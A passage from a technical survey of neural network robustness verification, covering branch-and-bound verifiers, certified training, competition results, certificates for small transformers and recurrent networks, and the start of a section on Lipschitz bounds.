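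The Reluplex program still proved several properties of these networks because it puts off splitting as long as it can. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, and temporarily allows some ReLU outputs not to match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only if the neuron keeps needing repair, which many never do.

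Most newer complete verifiers use branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole box, for instance with DeepPoly. If the bound does not prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two on an unstable neuron, with the neuron on in one subproblem and off in the other. It bounds both subproblems, discards any in which the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. The search ends when no subproblems are left, the verifier finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

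The earlier network computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 and outputs ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5.

| Subproblem | Upper bound on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on y1 |
| y1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| y1 on | (3x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on y2 |
| y1 on, y2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | proved |
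| y1 on, y2 on | 2x1 ≤ 2 | proved |

The proof needs three final cases instead of four, because when y1 is off, a single bound covers both states of y2. Such reductions make the method usable. If a network has 100 unstable neurons, a single bound that succeeds after ten splits can cover up to 2^90 combinations of neuron states.

The order of the splits matters a great deal, and verifiers choose it by rules of thumb. One verifier in König's comparison computes quick bounds for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest bounds. Splitting the input ranges often works better when a network has only a few inputs, as in many control systems. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons instead.

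### How certified training shortens the search

Certified training reduces k. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255. They got a lower bound by running 50 randomly altered copies of each image through the network, and an upper bound from IBP. The share is between 0.97% and 1.26% for the network trained with IBP, and between 1.53% and 3.42% for the one trained with MTL-IBP.

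In a network with 10,000 ReLUs, the higher figures would mean 126 and 342 unstable neurons. Even 2^126 combinations are far too many to check, so verification still depends on bounds tight enough to end the search early. Having fewer unstable neurons also makes the bounds tighter, because each one adds some looseness.

The next table shows how much the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 depends on the search. The first three columns of figures give certified accuracy with increasingly precise verifiers. The complete verifier, MN-BaB, combines branch-and-bound with multi-neuron relaxations.

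| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Certification time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 130,000 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 190,000 |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 160,000 |
| TAPS | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 110,000 |
| STAPS | 0.7% | 30.9% | 64.2% | 300,000 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 270,000 |

If IBP were the only verifier, the MTL-IBP network would have the lowest certified accuracy in the table instead of the highest. Its advantage comes from training that leaves more neurons unstable, which means verification needs more computation.

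CROWN-IBP could not verify about 5,550 of the test images that the MTL-IBP network classifies correctly. MN-BaB spent an average of roughly 49 seconds on each of these and proved robustness for about 4,100. For another 328 images, Mao and colleagues had neither a proof nor a successful attack. Running all 328 to the limit of 1,000 seconds per image would have taken 328,000 seconds, more than the total for the whole test set, so some of these runs must have ended early. The 328 images probably still account for much of the total.

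Certification took much less time on the other benchmarks. It took 1,800 to 6,900 seconds on MNIST at radius 0.1, 26,000 to 52,000 on MNIST at 0.3, and 19,000 to 65,000 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all on an older card. On TinyImageNet, certifying the MTL-IBP network took 5,100 seconds, about a thirtieth of its training time. That network classifies just 36% of the images correctly, and misclassified images need no proof.

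For adversarially trained networks, the search rarely finishes, and it timed out on all ten images that Mao and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks on such a network fail for 7,241 of the 10,000 test images. Running the search for the full 1,000 seconds on each of those images would take about 2,000 GPU-hours and might not certify any of them.

Trying a different verifier doesn't help much. In a test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the branch-and-bound verifiers MN-BaB and OVAL certified the same 6,436 images, and only 15 others were certified by one verifier but not the other.

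### Faster bounds for each subproblem

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem, which is precise but slow. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces these linear programs with back-substitution and two sets of adjustable numbers. The α values are the slopes of the lines that bound unstable ReLUs from below, and the β values account for the splits.

To see how adjusting the slopes helps, suppose the example network also subtracts x1 from its output. The true minimum is then 0. If both ReLUs have a lower line with slope α, back-substitution gives:

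ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) − x1 ≥ α(y1 + y2) − x1 = (2α − 1)x1

This bound can be as low as −1 with slope 0 or 1, the only values DeepPoly uses, but it is exactly 0 with slope 1/2. In a large network, α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which can stop at any time without making the proof unsound.

The β values deal with a different source of looseness. In the subproblem where y1 and y2 are both on, the original output is 2x1. Over the whole box this can be as low as −2, but an input with a negative x1 cannot switch both neurons on. Ordinary back-substitution ignores this restriction. In β-CROWN, the verifier subtracts a non-negative multiple of each neuron that the split has fixed as on:

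2x1 − β1·y1 − β2·y2

Since y1 and y2 are never negative in this subproblem, the subtraction cannot raise the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β1 = β2 = 1, the expression becomes 2x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0, which is the true minimum. For a neuron that is off, the sign reverses.

These steps consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many subproblems at once. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) reported in *Beta-CROWN* that branch-and-bound was up to a thousand times as fast with this method as with linear programs. When the verifier also adjusts the bounds of hidden neurons, the resulting bounds are generally tighter than those from typical linear programs.

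### Cutting planes and clipping

Further savings come from reusing what the verifier has already worked out. The method BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), learns from subproblems that the search has already settled. Suppose the verifier has proved the property whenever neurons A and B are on and C is off. Any remaining counterexample must differ in at least one of these three states. With a, b and c equal to 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this becomes a linear constraint:

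a + b + (1 − c) ≤ 2

Such a constraint is called a cutting plane because it cuts away part of the relaxation that cannot contain a counterexample. It applies throughout the rest of the search, including branches that split on other neurons first.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, instead use linear bounds to shrink the region that the verifier still has to examine. In the example with the limit of 2.5, the first bound on the output was x1 + 2. This already proves the property wherever x1 is at most 0.5, which is three quarters of the box. An ordinary verifier uses only the bound's maximum, 3, and discards this information.

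With clipping, the verifier keeps only the part where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1. There y1 and y2 both lie in [−0.5, 2], so the upper line of each ReLU is 0.8v + 0.4. The new upper bound on the output is 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the verifier proves the property without splitting any neuron.

A split also supplies a constraint for clipping. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, x1 lies in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1], and two unstable neurons receive x1 − 7x2 + 6 and 5x1 − x2 − 7. In the branch where the first neuron is off, x1 is at most 7x2 − 6, so x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 5/7. In this smaller box, the second neuron's input is always below −2.7, so that neuron is off too and needs no split.

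This version is called relaxed clipping because it keeps the region a box even when the constraint would allow a tighter shape. Complete clipping applies the constraints directly to the bounds of individual neurons. With one constraint, the tightest bound depends on a single multiplier, much like β, and the verifier can find its best value exactly by sorting a list with one entry per input. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time.

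Updating the bounds of hidden neurons during the search used to take too much computation. Salman, Yang and colleagues computed such bounds in *A convex relaxation barrier to tight robustness verification of neural networks* (2019) by solving two linear programs per neuron, which Zhou and colleagues consider too slow to repeat after every split. They tested a commercial solver, stopping it after only ten iterations, and it took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for complete clipping on a GPU. The bounds were about equally accurate. Repeating back-substitution is also slow. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, it can take 10 seconds per subproblem, whereas applying the stored formulas to a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

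The next table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties each version proved. The first row covers the stability of neural network controllers, the second covers the aircraft networks, and the third covers networks for computer systems.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
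| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but saves only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem takes about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halves the number of subproblems but makes the search much slower. Counting only subproblems therefore overstates the benefit. Relaxed clipping is faster on two of the three benchmarks.

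Complete clipping helps most on very long searches. For one drone controller, the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region to verify, only complete clipping finished in time, after 29 hours.

The gains on image classifiers are smaller. On a set of CIFAR-100 networks, β-CROWN proved 119 properties, BICCOS 121, and BICCOS with clipping 131, out of at most 168 that could be true. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three methods certified 47%, 51% and 51.5% of the images, with an upper limit of 65%. Five years of improvements to the search have narrowed the gaps between verified results and such upper limits, but have not closed them.

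### What has to fit in GPU memory

To compute bounds quickly, a verifier keeps the network's weights and the coefficient matrices from back-substitution in GPU memory. Branch-and-bound with α-CROWN also stores separate slopes for each combination of neuron, subproblem and output property, so the number of slopes grows with the number of subproblems the verifier processes together.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured memory use on an MNIST network whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes. Peak memory was 212 megabytes with batches of 512 subproblems and 1,537 megabytes with batches of 4,096, nearly all of it for slopes. Each additional subproblem therefore took about 0.37 megabytes. At that rate, a 24-gigabyte card would hold about 65,000 subproblems. That was the largest card available in the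 competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Far fewer subproblems of a larger network fit in memory at once. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the weights took about 95 megabytes and the slopes over 4 gigabytes, even though α-CROWN proved the property without any splits. A shortage of memory therefore also slows verification, because the verifier has to process the subproblems in smaller batches.

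Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splitting verification across two GPUs with techniques from large language model training. One of these, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices, so each GPU does part of the multiplication for a layer. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

However, the bounds became looser in deeper networks. Tight bounds on the hidden neurons would have required the GPUs to exchange data at every step of back-substitution, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used IBP for some of those neurons. The results matched the single-GPU bounds almost exactly on the shallowest MNIST network, but differed by up to 5.6 on one with more layers and by up to 792 on the deepest. The bounds are still sound, but they are useless for a proof when the margin is off by hundreds.

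The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Just before computing a layer, each GPU gets the rest of that layer's weights from the other GPU, and it deletes them afterwards. Both GPUs do the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on fully connected networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons. Networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer showed no worthwhile saving.

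Fully sharded data parallelism also saved no memory in branch-and-bound on the MNIST network. With batches of 4,096, each GPU used 1,541 megabytes, slightly more than a single GPU used on its own. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced an apparent 27-fold advantage in an early test to the two versions processing different numbers of subproblems. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. Fully sharded data parallelism also doesn't speed up the search, because every GPU repeats the same work. Giving each GPU its own share of the subproblems would speed it up.

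### Why faster hardware moves the limit only slightly

If a proof requires checking all 2^k combinations of states for k unstable neurons, a GPU twice as fast can handle one more neuron in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more. The highest rate in Zhou and colleagues' table is about 1.2 million subproblems per second, on lsnc without clipping. At that rate, a GPU would process 1.2 billion subproblems in 1,000 seconds, roughly the number of combinations for 30 neurons. A thousand such GPUs, with perfect parallel scaling, could handle about 40 neurons in the same time.

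Real searches grow more slowly than this because bounds eliminate most combinations early. Suppose each additional unstable neuron multiplies the work by only 1.1. A verifier that ran a thousand times faster could then handle about 72 more unstable neurons in the same time, which is less than 1% of the neurons in a network with 10,000 ReLUs.

König's results are consistent with this. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, the five CPU-based verifiers together settled 972 of the 2,500 cases, while the three GPU-based ones settled 2,364. But 1,316 of the 1,392 additional results were counterexamples, and the number of proofs rose only from 26 to 102. The GPU-based verifiers also use newer algorithms, so the hardware explains only part of the improvement.

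By the same arithmetic, reducing k by ten saves as much time in the worst case as using a GPU that is a thousand times faster. Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons by much more than ten. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons after IBP training as after a strong form of adversarial training.

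## Which architectures and model sizes can be verified

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends far more on the number of input values that may change, the network's depth and the kinds of operation it uses than on its parameter count. In a 2025 competition, the leading verifier settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each.

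### What verifiers attempt each year

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Each case combines a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. A benchmark is a set of related cases whose time limits can total at most six hours. Each team picks one of three rented machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a single GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

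In the 2025 competition results published by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 cases on the main track (95%). However, 1,080 of the 2,699 cases involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The 124 cases it did not settle all involve image classifiers.

The table gives its results on eight benchmarks from both tracks. Free inputs are the input values that a property allows to vary.

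| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |
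| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The last three rows make verifiers look somewhat weaker than they are. The benchmarks exclude images that a single run of CROWN could verify, and allow 100 seconds for each remaining image. For the transformers, they also exclude images with a known adversarial example.

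Some other high scores are doubtful. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, but 19 of those proofs conflict with counterexamples that are valid within a tiny rounding tolerance. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In another benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in every case, yet two tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the 50 properties.

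The 2026 competition kept the same machines and six-hour rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 cases. The organisers presented the results in July, and α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ninth place went to a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch-and-bound or a GPU. VGG16 and the vision transformers moved to the main track, where a benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants. VGG16 is still the largest network whose size the organisers list.

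### Few free inputs make large networks manageable

The image generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Only that distance and four numbers that control the surroundings can vary, so the verifier has to cover a five-dimensional box, regardless of the picture's size. Cutting each of the five ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 small boxes, and a GPU can bound the output over many of them at once. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 free colour values, cutting each range in half would give 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

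The guarantee is also narrower than local robustness. It covers every scene the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but not arbitrary changes to the pixels of those scenes.

Parameter counts can also include weights that contribute little to the computation. The two-level lattice networks consist of several separate computation paths, which the benchmark stacks into one fully connected network so that more tools can read it. The resulting weight matrices contain many zeros, and the parameter count includes them.

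VGG16 is a standard classifier for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. About 103 million of its 138 million parameters belong to one fully connected layer with only 4,096 neurons. Some of the benchmark's properties change a single pixel, which affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. Every other neuron in that layer has one known value, so it is stable and adds no error. The affected area widens from layer to layer.

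Other VGG16 properties let all 150,528 colour values change. The published totals combine these with the one-pixel properties, so a score of 18 out of 18 is weak evidence that verifiers could prove ordinary robustness for VGG16 at a radius such as 2/255.

A verifier can handle many varying inputs if the allowed change is small enough. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters classify indoor scenes, and 5,376 input values may vary. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 cases, but the property covers only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

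A verifier can find counterexamples even when a network has many free inputs. The benchmark with the most free inputs uses an aerospace network with 1.2 million, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in each of its six cases.

The ReluSplitter benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of unstable neurons. Its networks come from earlier competitions and are rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The tool nnenum settled all 186 of the ordinary collision-avoidance cases but only 24 of the 220 ReluSplitter cases. This comparison is loose because some of the ReluSplitter networks are based on image classifiers. Still, α,β-CROWN did not settle 49 of the 220 cases, and these cases had three times the usual time limit.

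### Depth compounds the error, width much less

IBP loses precision at every layer, and the losses multiply. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this with tightness, the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. CTBench uses the same measure. In the two-input example without its ReLUs, the output y1 + y2 equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. IBP gives [−4, 4], so the tightness is 1/2.

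In an untrained network the weights have random signs, so contributions along different paths largely cancel. IBP ignores the cancellation. For a network with two affine layers, no ReLUs and d neurons in between, the expected tightness is close to:

√(π / (2d))

With 500 neurons, the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. For L layers, the tightness is at most this value raised to the power of L/2, with the exponent rounded down. Seven layers give at most 0.056³, so the intervals are at least 5,700 times too wide. Doubling the width would raise this factor to about 16,000, while doubling the depth would raise it to more than 500 million. In experiments, the tightness of untrained ReLU networks also fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

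IBP training removes much of this looseness by restricting the weights. IBP is exact on the two-layer network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. With 500 inputs and 500 outputs, the combined weight matrix has 250,000 entries. If no weight is zero, training can freely choose the signs of only 999 entries, and those signs determine the rest.

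This restriction helps explain why natural accuracy falls. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a natural accuracy of 81.2%. SABR gave 0.18 and 75.6%, and IBP gave 0.80 and 63.0%.

Mao and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at the same radius. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions and so should fit the training images better. Widening a seven-layer network by a factor of up to 16 kept increasing that share, though by less and less.

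### Why CNN7 is still the standard

That peak is one good reason to use CNN7. Convention is probably another, since a new training method is easiest to compare with older ones when they all use the same network.

Wider networks do slightly better on test images but need much more computation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3%. At 8/255, plain IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although the paper reports an improvement in all settings.

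On TinyImageNet at a perturbation radius of 1/255, better training helped far more than extra neurons. The double-width CNN7 trained with SABR certified 21.4% of the test images and had 29.0% accuracy on unmodified images. The carefully tuned ordinary-width MTL-IBP network of 2026 certified 30.7% and had 39.8% accuracy on unmodified images.

The CIFAR-10 version of CNN7 has 17.2 million parameters, more than the common image classifier ResNet-18, which has about 12 million. The bigger difference is in image size, since TinyImageNet images have 64 × 64 pixels, about a twelfth as many as the images that ResNet-18 and VGG16 usually receive. Image classifiers with about a billion parameters also have certificates, but these come from Lipschitz bounds instead of the verifiers discussed here.

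### Residual links and normalisation

A residual link adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. IBP treats the two terms as independent, which can make its bounds too wide. Suppose a block computes x + g(x), where g(x) = −x/2 and x lies in [−1, 1]. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], but IBP adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Back-substitution avoids this overestimate here because it adds the coefficients 1 and −1/2 before inserting the range of x. But the program must carry coefficients back along both branches and keep one set until the other arrives.

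Some verifiers still have limited or no support for residual links. α,β-CROWN handles the competition's large CIFAR-100 network, which is almost identical to ResNet-18. But nnenum gained some support for residual links only in 2026, and the newer tool Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

Batch normalisation does not make a network harder to verify. During training, it rescales each value using the average and spread over a batch of images. In the finished network those statistics are fixed, so the operation is a multiplication and an addition that a program can merge into a neighbouring affine layer.

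Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and variance from the current input. Every output then depends on every value in the layer through a square root and a division, and a verifier has to bound this dependence with a relaxation.

Layer normalisation has a helpful property, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Before the final rescaling, the d normalised values add up to 0 and their squares add up to d. No value can therefore exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude, a limit reached when all the others are equal. For the 768 values per token in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the limit is 27.7. This stops the bounds from growing indefinitely as layers are added, but an interval from −27.7 to 27.7 is far too wide to prove much.

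### What attention adds

Splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases removes its error, but for smooth functions and products of two variables, each split only reduces the error.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, uses both products and a function called softmax. For every pair of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, it multiplies a query vector from one by a key vector from the other to get a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention then multiplies the value vectors by these weights and adds the results to get the output.

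Intervals lose information at each step. If a query and a key both equal the same number x in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. After the softmax, intervals don't capture the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights that sum to 1 and lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. A verifier that uses only the intervals cannot prove that the first weight is the largest, because the first two could both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3. The first is therefore at least 0.2 larger than the second, and it is also larger than the third, which is at most 0.4.

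The vision transformers in the competition are deliberately small. Their designers reduced them to two and three layers with three attention heads each (attention operations that run in parallel) and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The two-layer model divides a CIFAR-10 image into only 4 patches and the three-layer model into 16, so each head computes 16 or 256 scores per layer.

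The designers trained both models adversarially and added a small IBP term to the three-layer model's loss. The models have natural accuracies of 59.8% and 62.2%, and the radius to verify is 1/255. Even so, PyRAT, the second-place verifier, proved only 83 of the 200 cases.

By comparison, the base version of the original vision transformer has 12 layers, 12 heads and 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as either benchmark model. It divides a photograph into 196 patches, which gives about 38,000 attention scores per head in each layer. The competition's object detector is also a reduced version of an existing model, YOLOv2. Its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels.

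### What has been proved about language models

Competition benchmarks on language do not verify the language model itself. In safeNLP, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons sorts these into two classes. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

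α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples for the other 647. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated, and any other wording whose numbers happen to fall inside the box. It gives no guarantee for a paraphrase that the language model places outside it.

Zhang and colleagues analysed transformers, mostly to verify findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a network do. Such findings usually come from single inputs. The researchers checked whether they still hold under any small change to the numbers that represent the tokens, for instance whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. The changes covered are at most about 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the guarantee does not cover replacing even one word.

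The method describes the region with polynomials, which exactly represent the product of queries and keys if no layer normalisation comes first. The number of terms would grow very rapidly over many layers, so for later layers the method approximates all the earlier ones by a single linear function and adds an allowance for the error.

The next table gives the share of cases certified. The upper limit is the share for which an attack found no violation.

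| Model and property | Radius | Certified | Upper limit | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, attention in second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, attention in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, attention in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment of a sentence | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7 |
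| GPT-2 small, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, nearly three times GPT-2 small's 124 million, but verifying an input on it took over 120 times as long, at half the perturbation radius. The second-layer tests used inputs of only eight tokens. The certified share of GPT-2 small's next-token predictions fell from 90% to 40% when the comparison included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

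In the second layer of GPT-2 small, IBP certified 26.9% of the cases, while CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds, certified only 0.2% because its linear bounds became extremely loose when propagated backward through the softmax.

Only the first-layer attention results are strict proofs. The error allowance for later layers is a sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, and sampling can miss the worst case. Attacks found no violation of a certificate in 450 tests, which supports the certificates but doesn't prove them. The paper also describes a guaranteed error bound, but its main results use the tighter sampled estimate.

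An earlier study of GPT-2 small identified two first-layer heads that link a repeated name to its first appearance. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. At radius 0.0005, the most-attended token provably stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. At 0.002, neither head could be certified on any sentence. Loose bounds probably explain little of the difference between the two heads, since certified shares in this layer are close to the attack limit overall.

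Language models in use are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, almost 500 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. People also give these models many thousands of tokens at a time, and the number of attention scores grows with the square of the input length.

### Recurrent networks and unlimited context

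Recurrent networks avoid that growth because they process one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, called the state. IBP can bound the state with a fixed amount of computation per token, but the intervals may widen with every step.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show that the outcome depends on how the state changes. In Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, each number h in the state follows the rule:

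new h = a·h + u

Both a and u depend on the current tokens, and a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a is always 0.9 and u can vary by 0.1 in either direction. The radius of the interval for h then converges to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 as the text gets longer. Given the intervals for a and u, the repeated updates add no error of their own.

Other recurrent networks rotate their state. In one of the paper's examples, each step shrinks the true state by 15%, but the IBP box grows by 20% because its sides must stay parallel to the axes as the state rotates. After 100 steps, the IBP radius is about 200 million times the input radius, while the true state stays within 5 times that radius. Enclosing the state in a disk instead of a box solves this problem because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape.

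The older LSTM and GRU networks have a different structure that neither boxes nor disks suit. When one token 128 steps back could vary, IBP certified none of the test documents. CROWN gave useful bounds at 64 steps, but each bound took almost three minutes on a processor with four threads.

Xie and Alanwar used the Mamba-type rule to certify text of unlimited length. A certificate covers a film review preceded by any number of copies of a given block of text, and allows words to be replaced with synonyms. minGRU, a modified GRU that follows the same rule as Mamba, classified 83.7% of unmodified reviews correctly and had such a certificate for 72.2%. For similar networks, computing a certificate took less than a second on a single thread.

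The reviews are at most 512 tokens long, and a part of the state with a = 0.9999 reaches only 5% of its final interval width in that time. Certified training on reviews alone can therefore lower the loss by making parts of the state change more slowly, without reducing their final width. To prevent this, Xie and Alanwar added the bound for unlimited text to the loss and, in the main version, limited how long the state retains information.

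That version is robust partly because it loses information about earlier input. After 4,096 words of neutral text, its state held no detectable trace of a review it had processed before. Mamba performed worse with the same training, and two of its three runs ended below 78% natural accuracy.

The guarantee is also much weaker when the preceding text is not a fixed, repeated block. The method certified 75.7% of reviews for minGRU and 85.5% for Mamba when the preceding text was a single repeated token, but it certified none when the text could be any sequence drawn from a set of 8 tokens. These networks all have two layers of width 64, whereas the published Mamba language models have up to 2.8 billion parameters.

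## Certifying larger models with Lipschitz bounds and random sampling

Image classifiers with one to two billion parameters now have robustness certificates, although the largest network in the verification competition has 138 million. Their designers limit how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, so a proof takes little more computation than a prediction. Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier by running it on many noisy copies of each input, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

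Both methods mainly measure changes to an image by Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The box used so far limits each colour value separately (ℓ∞). Lipschitz methods commonly use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, which lets one colour value change by 36 of its 255 steps, or 1,296 values change by one step each. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.65 steps.

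The corners of a box of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255, from the image. A Euclidean certificate needs at least that radius to cover the box, while a certificate for the box covers a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, so certified accuracies for the two distances are not directly comparable.

### A certificate from one forward pass

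Suppose a two-class classifier outputs a single score and predicts the class from its sign. If the score has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most Kr. The sign therefore cannot change within a radius of m/K, where the margin m is the absolute value of the score. For example, a score of 0.6 and a constant of 2 give a radius of 0.3.

With more than two classes, the margin m is the gap between the two highest logits. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, an input change of size r can at worst lower the top logit and raise the second-highest by Kr/√2 each, which shrinks the margin by √2·Kr. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the certified radius as m/(√2·K). Once K is known, computing this radius requires only the logits from one forward pass.

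A large margin doesn't guarantee a large certified radius unless K is small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Why the product of layer constants is loose

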